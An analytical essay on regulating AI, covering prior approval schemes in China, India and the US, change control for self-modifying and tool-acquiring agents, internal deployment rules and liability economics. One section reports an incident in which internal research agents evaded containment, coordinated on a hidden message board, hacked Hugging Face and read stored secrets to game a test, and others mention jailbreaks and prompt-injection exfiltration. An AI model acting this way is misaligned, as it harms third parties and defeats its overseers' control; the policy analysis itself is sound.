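Harm from AI may also cross borders. A dangerous drug mainly hurts the people who take it, so a country that refuses approval protects its own patients even if its neighbours are careless. But a model that helps someone break into computers can harm people in countries that never allowed it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter more for AI than for medicine, and that lax countries may attract laboratories and data centres. But they don't think a race to the bottom is inevitable. European drug regulation was long weaker than American regulation and later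 moved towards it.

### What approval has in its favour

Carpenter and Ezell don't treat any of this as proof that approval can't work. At first, most medicines in the United States didn't need approval. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed officials to inspect and remove products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Tests improved over the same period, partly because regulators demanded them. An AI authority might likewise start by requiring reports and use them to learn what to test. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harm might come before the authority has learned enough.

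The best reason to require approval before release is that some harms are both enormous and irreversible, so the law has to act before they happen. A court can order a company to pay for a crashed car, but no payment could undo an engineered epidemic, and the company responsible might go bankrupt long before it had paid. If only a few companies can build a system capable of such harm, it is enough for approval to cover those companies for now.

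One proposal from 2026 is about as small as an approval scheme could be. The government would set a safety standard, independent auditors would test each system against it before release, an authority could block any system that failed, and developers would report incidents afterwards. The scheme would initially cover the ten to twelve developers that spend at least about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, for the whole system it supplies and not just the weights. A company that suspects its own model is unsafe can't easily hold it back while its rivals release theirs, but it could if they all had to pass the same audit.

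The spending limit exempts start-ups and universities, but it also exempts open-weight developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The proposal would extend the rules to a smaller developer that demonstrates a dangerous capability or releases a capable open model, but by then people will have downloaded the open model. The proposal also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be before the authority blocks a release, so an auditor wouldn't know what counts as a pass.

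### The objection that licensing cannot last

Licensing became a prominent idea in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license AI work above a certain scale. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, replied that malicious developers would not apply for licences. Governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability was falling. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, was trained on 384 chips for 60 days, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimated the cost at under $1 million. They thought licensing would work for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to train an equally capable model for anyone to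 police them.

They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry. Thousands of applications would then depend on the same few models and share their security flaws. The licensed companies would gain influence over what counts as acceptable speech and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that other developers would imitate leading models, and catching up now takes months rather than "a few years". But few developers can afford to build a leading model. A licensing requirement that applied only to them would be enforceable, though regulators would have to keep shifting it to newer models as older ones spread.

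Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated without any licensing requirement. Licensing could still harm competition, since fees and delays would weigh more heavily on small firms. This objection is in some tension with the objection that licensing can't be enforced, because a rule that nobody can enforce shouldn't stifle competition much. Both could be true if honest small companies obeyed the rule and dishonest ones ignored it, which would be the worst outcome.

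Governments have tried at least three forms of prior permission, and they asked it of very different numbers of people.

### China

China has the largest scheme. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's safety and file it with the authorities. Officials call this filing rather than licensing, but in practice a company needs a filing number before launching the service.

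The company tests the service itself or hires someone to do it, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The provincial office reviews them and passes the application to the national office. Under technical guidance from February 2024, which listed 31 kinds of risk, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The service had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. It also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. Companies that only build on a model already on file go through a simpler local registration.

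The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had 302 services on file at the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, besides several hundred local registrations. So an approval system can handle hundreds of applicants. This is easier in China because the applicants want to reach the Chinese public, which they can hardly do in secret, and because app stores and internet companies there already answer to the state.

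The scheme also avoids the two hardest steps. It covers public services, which are easier to identify than models, and many of its tests look for unacceptable answers, such as political content that the government forbids. Examiners can count such answers, whereas nobody can count the ways in which a model might help an attacker. Companies and research institutes that don't offer their systems to the public in mainland China are exempt, as are services only for users abroad. A Chinese developer can therefore publish weights for foreigners to download, and those users will learn little from the scheme about the danger.

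### India

India told far more people to get permission before release, but dropped the demand after two weeks. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told internet platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Platforms had 15 days to report on their compliance. The ministry didn't specify a test that models had to pass, and almost every language model is unreliable by some definition.

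Start-ups and investors objected. On 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the demand applied to large platforms, not start-ups. The ministry issued a new advisory on 15 March that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models instead.

India withdrew the rule before trying to enforce it, so it never learned whether developers would have evaded it. The ministry had prepared poorly. It had no settled definition of the product and no procedure for applicants, and within three days it had to narrow the group the rule covered. A large country can identify the large platforms, but it can't set up an office to approve everyone who builds on a model without preparing first.

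### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to take two models off the market after release. Anthropic had made Claude Fable 5 available to the general public with safeguards. It had released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed, to a smaller group. On 12 June 2026 the company received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those it employed. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing for clients, the United States is not known to have used export controls against a particular leading model before.

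Anthropic cut off everyone's access to the affected models because it could not check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned on 1 July.

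The order followed a report that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the method was narrow, that it was essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the American government, AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic suspected that no developer could prevent every jailbreak and argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

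This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor because the decision went against it. But even if the government was right, nobody had told developers in advance how resistant a model must be. The weeks of testing before release didn't settle the matter either, because there was no rule for making a decision based on the results.

The order clearly showed the government's power over a known developer, since one letter removed a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected enforcement to require extraordinary powers, but an existing trade law was enough for a company like Anthropic. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would still have applied to the company, but it would not have removed the copies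 other people had downloaded. The order also cut off American customers, although the government had forbidden the model only to foreigners.

| Case | Who needed permission | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China, since August 2023 | Providers of public services in mainland China | Hundreds of services on file |
| India, March 2024 | At first, any platform with an untested or unreliable model | Ministry dropped the demand after 14 days |
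| United States, June 2026 | One company, for two models | Access suspended within hours and restored after the order ended |

### Voluntary review and the bills in Congress

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to new models before release, but did not create a mandatory licence. The order against Anthropic in the same month gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. Bove reports that Anthropic has since promised to let federal authorities test its leading models before release. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman wrote on X that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the work on Fable 5 as an effort to "analyze and approve" it.

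That is close to approval in practice, but it has no application form, published standard, or deadline for an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to cooperate because they are large American companies with much to lose. Foreign developers have much less reason, and anonymous developers have none.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed more formal approval requirements. Under their 2023 framework, as described by Guha and colleagues, an independent body would have licensed sophisticated general-purpose models and AI for high-risk uses. Their narrower Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Developers who deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but they would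 not have to pass the tests to release it. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight.

Congress has passed neither bill. The threshold in the 2025 bill would cover the largest American developers and few others. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fall far below it.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

If Congress did create a licence, developers could challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid someone to publish until an official agrees. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think an approval requirement could survive such a challenge, depending on what the law restricts.

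Their main precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but the government treated it as a weapon that needed an export licence. The lower court agreed with him that software could be speech. The appeal court did not extend this to object code, the version of a program that instructs a machine and that people don't normally read. The case isn't binding precedent, and later courts have asked how much a given piece of software expresses ideas and how much it only performs a function.

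On this reasoning, training algorithms are probably speech, because engineers write them, read them and teach them to students. Weights probably aren't, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one at a time, and they serve as instructions to a computer. An opponent could answer that the comparison fails because a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so no one can separate its working parts from its expressive ones. Mark and Scher accept that courts would probably protect text that a person makes with a model, just as they protect what people say with other tools. They doubt that a court would give the model itself speech rights.

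A court might uphold a licensing requirement even if it found that the requirement restricted speech. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order not to publish a piece of research, from an administrative one, such as a licensing procedure. A classic restraint is lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable danger, but a licensing procedure can be lawful if it has proper safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor rather than the film-maker. In FDA drug approval, by contrast, the applicant must supply the proof and may wait for months. If courts treated AI models like films, a licensing system closely modelled on the FDA's would be hard to defend.

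An agency couldn't claim the power to license on its own. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher regard administrative law as the largest obstacle to approval, partly because ordinary rulemaking is slow compared with AI development.

Mark and Scher consider due process a smaller problem. The Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away something to which a person is legally entitled. A company has a weak claim to such a procedure when it only hopes for a licence, and a stronger one once it holds the licence. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Export controls avoid much of this problem because Congress has exempted them from most of the usual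 administrative procedure, which helps to explain how the government could act against Fable 5 in an afternoon. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases and asked that the process be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

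## Systems that change after approval or act before it

An approval covers the version of a system that the authority examined. When someone changes the system, the authority has to decide whether the approval still holds. Requiring a new application for every change would leave developers waiting for answers much of the year, but requiring none would let a developer get a harmless version approved and then sell a different one.

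Approval at release also comes too late for harm that a system does while its developer is still testing it.

### Changes by the developer and by others

Many changes are routine. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a retailer that buys a program for ranking job applicants. The vendor may replace the program's language model with a newer one, which could make the rankings much more or less accurate. The retailer may retrain the program on the past year's applications and find that it now treats some demographic groups slightly differently. Or a manager may lower the shortlist cut-off in the settings, which affects who gets an interview without altering any code or training data. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or commented on the series that includes the paper.

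A system can also get worse when nobody has changed it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses programs from different vendors. One estimates how likely a patient is to die or suffer a serious complication within 30 days of an operation. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set how easily its alarm goes off. The vendor of the risk program recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm program was tested with the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. An authority that had approved the two programs separately would have no record of any change to the alarm.

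An authority has a harder time tracking changes when outsiders fine-tune a system or someone adds new tools to it, because the people making these changes may have no contact with the original developer.

### Changes by the system itself

Some systems change without anyone issuing an update. In continual learning, a system keeps adjusting itself as it works, for instance when users correct it. An agent with stored memory may keep the same weights but save notes and read them later, so something it found on Monday affects what it does on Tuesday. Other agents rewrite their own code.

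In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would make it better at its task. Nobody has found a practical way to build one. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with testing.

The experiment uses coding agents, which write and edit software. Because an agent is itself software, improving it is also a coding task. The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects some as parents, and each parent edits a copy of its own code to produce a new agent. The system adds the promising new agents to the archive and discards the others. The archive lets the system return to an older agent and try a different change, instead of always building on the latest one.

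The agents in this experiment could not edit the procedure that chose the parents and maintained the archive. An authority could therefore, in principle, examine that procedure once, even though it could not examine every agent in advance. In later systems, less stays fixed for an authority to examine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit its own procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, so an agent with poor results today may still be worth keeping. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Its code can therefore change between the start and end of a job, with no release in between at which anyone could check it.

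These research systems write software, and their success at improving themselves on coding tests doesn't show that they could keep improving without limit. But an ordinary developer could use the same methods, some of which need no new training of the underlying model.

### AI that helps to build its successor

AI can also change the next model instead of itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code and had described its model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Altman had set OpenAI the goal of having "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

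The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. Suppose that writing code takes up a fraction f of a research project, and that AI makes this part s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If writing code takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would go only twice as fast, because researchers would still have to choose the experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. AI-written code may also need a good deal of checking. Amodei and Altman were describing their own companies, and both have an interest in making their models look useful.

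The same formula shows why Altman's goal matters. An automated researcher would also choose experiments and interpret results, so f would be much closer to one. If AI took over 95% of the work and made it ten times faster, research would go almost seven times faster. Progress would then be limited by whatever AI still couldn't speed up, such as the supply of chips.

A successor is a new model, so it would need its own approval under a licensing scheme. But the authority might not have examined the internal model that helped build it.

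### Approving the changes in advance

A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a law firm's summary, explains that this applies only to changes the plan covers.

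A program that marks possible lung tumours on chest X-rays might retrain every month on new images. The plan could limit changes to retraining on the same kind of X-ray, for the same disease and patient group. It could require the company to test each new version on several thousand X-rays whose diagnoses doctors had confirmed, and to keep the old version unless the new one found at least 95% of the tumours without raising too many false alarms. The company would also have to identify and check for ways retraining might do harm, such as making the program worse at reading images from older machines. The FDA would review all this once and could then leave the company to make twelve updates a year.

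If the plan let each monthly version have a detection rate one percentage point lower than the last, a program that started by finding 95% of tumours could fall to 83% within a year without breaking the rule. The company should therefore test every version against the one the FDA approved.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, recruitment and education. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as new and requires another assessment. If someone else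 makes the change, they become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

The Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider fixed the changes in advance, assessed them and documented them. The company with the X-ray program could put the limits from its American plan into its European assessment, and the monthly retraining would then not count as a substantial modification. Training the program to find heart disease as well would count as one, because it would give the program a new purpose.

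As CERRE points out, providers can decide how much to include in the original assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves room for later changes. This is sensible if the provider has tested the whole range, but the provider may describe future changes so vaguely that almost anything seems to have been foreseen.

None of these rules apply yet to high-risk systems. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Systems already in service by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company with an old system will therefore have a reason to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the system safer.

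### A compute test for modified models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, however often its developer updates it. An update therefore doesn't require a fresh approval, but the developer must still keep the documentation up to date and, if the model may pose systemic risk, keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

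The Commission normally treats someone other than the original provider who modifies a model as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the cutoff would be 10^25 FLOP. If the person modifying a model with systemic risk can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold for such models, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

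The Commission made the test relative because the compute needed to train a model on a given amount of extra data usually grows with the model's size. A fixed limit would have been harsher on people who modify large models. Someone who exceeds the threshold generally has to document only the modification, but if the original model had systemic risk, they take on all the duties for models of that kind.

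The European Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may meet the test. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, even though it is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken those refusals. Someone who did this to the model above with 10^21 FLOP would have used one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to become its provider. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using less than a third of the original compute, and it is unclear how the test applies when their total exceeds a third.

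### An agent that acquires new tools

The same devices work badly for a general office agent. Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that can search the web and summarise documents. Later the agent connects to the company's email and personnel records, and starts writing small programs when it lacks a tool for a job.

The FDA would not regulate this agent, but if a regulator used the FDA's method, nobody could write the list of planned changes, because the agent will choose or create some of the tools later. The developer also could not test every combination of tools. An agent that can use or leave out each of 20 tools has 2^20, or just over a million, possible sets, and every new tool doubles the number. Most of those sets are harmless, but an agent that can read private files, browse the web and send email could follow an instruction hidden on a web page and send the files to a stranger,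 even though each tool had passed its own test.

The European rule on substantial modification is hard to apply to a general assistant that has never had a conformity assessment, as may often be the case, because there is no assessed version to compare with the new one. Someone who adapts the assistant for recruitment becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But if the assistant begins ranking job applicants as part of a larger task, nobody has decided to adapt it for recruitment. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

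Mayer Brown describes draft Commission guidance that would close part of this gap. If a provider markets a system for broad use and does not exclude high-risk uses, the law will treat those uses as intended. The provider would then have to meet the high-risk requirements or rule the uses out. But an agent can still rank applicants even if the provider's instructions rule that out, unless the software prevents it.

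The compute test misses the change entirely, since connecting an agent to a database takes no training.

| Device | X-ray program that retrains monthly | Office agent that acquires tools |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The company can describe and test each month's change in advance | Nobody can list the future tools or test every combination |
| EU substantial modification | Retraining within assessed limits needs no new assessment | There may be no earlier assessment, and no one may have chosen the new purpose |
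| Commission's compute test | Does not apply, because the program is not a general-purpose model | New tools use no training compute |

A company could make its agent easier to approve by allowing only a fixed list of tools and requiring a person to agree to each addition. This would make the agent more like the X-ray program but less useful, because much of its value comes from handling jobs that nobody planned for.

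### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many training environments, it gave agents neither internet access nor a way to communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for others on 12 May on a shared internal service, which later became an improvised message board. Another agent reached the internet on 26 May.

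OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with a security problem in early July did not realise how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided to let the evaluation continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had created another board.

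One of those tests, ExploitGym, asks models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers elsewhere, and from 10 July they used accounts and flaws they had found to break into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

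The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's scoring program required. But they had read a public description of the test and inferred that the program would also check how they had found the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Axios reports that by then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

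An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. It later found that one of the research model's training runs had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which may have taught them to do so.

OpenAI is the main source for this history. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore can't determine why OpenAI failed to act on the warnings in May and June.

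Approval before release would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. More demanding approval could make such accidents more likely, because an authority deciding whether a model is too good at hacking would want results from tests like ExploitGym, and developers have to run those tests before they know how well the model can hack. Any law that requires dangerous tests therefore also needs rules about where and how developers run them.

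The message board also makes change control harder. Agents learned methods from one another and sometimes took on one another's goals, so their behaviour changed during the tests without any new training. A plan that covered each agent separately would have missed this.

### Rules for models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Kwon and Casper argue that it can be riskier than public release in some respects. Staff may use versions that comply with any request, and the models may be able to edit the company's code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers can't report problems with a model they have never seen.

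The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but its rules for general-purpose models start to apply when the developer places a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market when the model is essential to providing a product or service to others, or when its use affects people's rights in the EU. Kwon and Casper think most models in regular internal use would fall under the Act, because companies build them into larger systems. They also think the Act's exemption for scientific research should not cover the use of AI to speed up commercial development.

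The Act generally exempts testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. So a research model that OpenAI was only evaluating might well have been exempt, at least until its agents got out of the test environment.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, explicitly require large frontier developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers must review those assessments before using a model inside the company "extensively", a term neither law defines. They must also send the state a confidential summary every three months. The comparison below follows Kwon and Casper, who wrote in January 2026, so it omits later amendments to the New York law.

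| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Often, but the boundary with research and testing is uncertain | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yes, for large frontier developers with a link to the state |
| Regular information | A general account of safety procedures; detailed model reports only for models placed on the market | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries and registration every two years |
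| Incident reports | Serious incidents throughout a model's life | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Not part of the comparison | Yes, for staff who work on critical safety risks | None |

The reporting deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. Counting from 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. The more important period was the 68 days between the first note on 12 May and the alert on 19 July, when people inside the company had pieces of the evidence but had not put them together. In a quarterly summary at the end of June, they could have told the state only what they understood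 by then.

Small changes create a similar problem. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. Each change may look too minor to report, but together they make the model much more capable. The state laws let the company decide when a modification is substantial. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also relies largely on the developer's judgement, although it names access to new tools as a reason to update a model report. The EU and the states could reduce this discretion by requiring developers to measure changes from the last full assessment instead of from the previous day.

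The federal bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would be weaker on this point. It would let officials demand code, training data and weights from any developer it covers, but its main penalty applies to deployment outside the company. Officials would also have to know that an internal model existed before they could ask for it. Registration, as in New York, gives them the names of developers but not a list of the models those developers are running.

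Nuclear regulators in the United States avoid much of this difficulty by keeping inspectors at power plants, with access to real-time monitoring data. An equivalent for AI would be to have outside evaluators work continuously inside the laboratories. That is practical for a dozen large developers. But stricter rules would also affect harmless research, and Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line could discourage useful experiments.

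## Enforcement and liability after harm

A fine or a lawsuit comes too late to stop the accident that led to it, but it can prevent other accidents if developers expect to be punished and so take more care. Economists have worked out that whether they do depends as much on the developer's wealth as on the size of the penalty.

### When a penalty makes a developer careful

Suppose a developer can take a precaution that costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by d. After an accident there is a probability p that someone holds the developer to account and wins a penalty L, which may be damages or a fine. The developer can't pay more than its assets, A. If it cares only about money, it takes the precaution when:

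p × min(L, A) × d > c

The term min(L, A) means the smaller of L and A.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the probability of an accident from 3% to 2%, and half of all accidents lead to a $1 billion penalty. For a company with $50 billion, the precaution reduces expected penalties by 0.5 × $1 billion × 0.01, or $5 million, so the company takes it. A company with $5 million can lose only $5 million, so the precaution reduces its expected penalties by 0.5 × $5 million × 0.01, or $25,000, and the company doesn't take it.

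Legislators often raise the penalty to make up for a low chance of catching offenders. This works for the first company but not the second.

| Chance of being held to account | Penalty | Saving for the company with $50 billion | Saving for the company with $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $5 million | $25,000 |
| 10% | $1 billion | $1 million | $5,000 |
| 10% | $5 billion | $5 million | $5,000 |

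With a 50% chance of a penalty, a company needs more than $400 million in assets before a $2 million precaution pays for itself. Even if courts penalized the small company every time, the precaution would save it only $50,000 in expected penalties.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed this reasoning in the 1980s. In the model that Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, describes, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. If a(x) is the probability of an accident after it has spent x, and h is the harm an accident would do, the company minimises:

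x + a(x) × p × min(h, A)

Society would be better off if the company minimised the cost of care plus the whole expected harm, x + a(x) × h. The company's own expected cost equals this sum only when victims always sue and the company can always pay. If the harm in the example is $1 billion, the precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm and is worth taking if it costs less than that. The rich company will spend at most $5 million on it, because it expects to escape liability half the time. A $2 billion penalty each time it is held liable would correct this by raising its average payment to the full $1 billion.

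*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that people with few assets take too little care and engage in dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. The paper's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, a small company might publish a modified AI model because it would not have to pay for all the harm.

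The choice between strict liability and negligence can affect whether a company takes precautions. Strict liability makes a company pay for every accident it causes, so a precaution saves it money only on the accidents that the precaution prevents. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing. For a company with $200 million, the precaution saves 0.5 × $200 million × 0.01, or $1 million, under strict liability, which is too little to make it worthwhile. Under negligence, the precaution removes the company's liability for the whole 3% risk and saves 0.5 × $200 million × 0.03, or $3 million, which is enough. The company with $5 million would save only $75,000 under negligence and would still do nothing. Negligence also leaves the victims of a careful company without compensation and requires a court to know what reasonable care would have been.

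In practice p and A are linked. Scherer notes that plaintiffs' lawyers choose cases for their potential to bring a lucrative settlement, not for how much future harm a verdict might prevent. A developer with no money is therefore also less likely to be sued. Shavell lists criminal liability among the possible remedies. Prison can deter someone who has nothing to lose financially, but it is expensive for the state, and prosecutors first have to find the person.

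### Liability compared with regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that how far a society relies on regulation before harm or liability after it should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because it leaves the decision about care to the company, which knows its own business better than an official does. Suppose half of all developers could each cause $10 million of harm and the other half $190 million, and the regulator can't tell them apart. The regulator would have to set one standard, suited to the average of $100 million. The first group would then spend too much on safety and the second too little.

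Liability works well for a leading AI company that has tested its own model for months, but less well for someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model without knowing what else it can do. A government institute that has examined dozens of models may know more about the danger than that person. Shavell allows for this in an extension of his economic model, in which the regulator knows something about the risk that the companies don't. If companies underestimate the danger, the case for regulation gets stronger.

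A developer's inability to pay for the harm it causes favours regulation over liability, for the reasons in the table. This argument is strongest for the many small developers and weakest for the dozen large ones.

The case for regulation is also stronger when those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit. Shavell had in mind damage to health and the environment, where victims often can't trace a harm to its source or each loses too little to sue. Many harms from AI are similar. Someone who receives a fraudulent email seldom knows that a model wrote it, let alone which model or who modified it.

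Liability costs less to run than regulation because courts have work to do only when something goes wrong, which is the central argument of *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012). Inspectors have to check all companies, including those that would never have hurt anyone. If only five of five hundred developers ever cause serious harm, investigating those five costs much less than inspecting all five hundred. The saving shrinks if investigators have to trace each anonymous developer through several countries.

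For small and anonymous developers, two of the four considerations firmly favor regulation. But Shavell's model assumes that everyone has to meet the regulator's standard before they can start. That is realistic for a nuclear plant, but a person who fine-tunes a model at home can start without approval, so the anonymity that protects them from lawsuits also protects them from the regulator. Liability does fail against such people, but that doesn't mean regulation would do better.

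For larger developers, the model supports combining regulation with liability. If these companies have a reasonable amount to lose, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the fear of lawsuits will make the most dangerous companies do more than the standard requires. If they have very little to lose, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the regulator. A regulator would be unnecessary if companies could pay for all the harm they caused and victims always sued.

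### Harm that nobody could pay for

Even the largest company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, if the harm is big enough. If an epidemic or an electricity grid failure would do $1 trillion of damage, a precaution that lowers its probability by one percentage point prevents $10 billion of expected harm. A company worth $50 billion, certain to lose everything if the disaster happened, would pay at most $500 million for that precaution.

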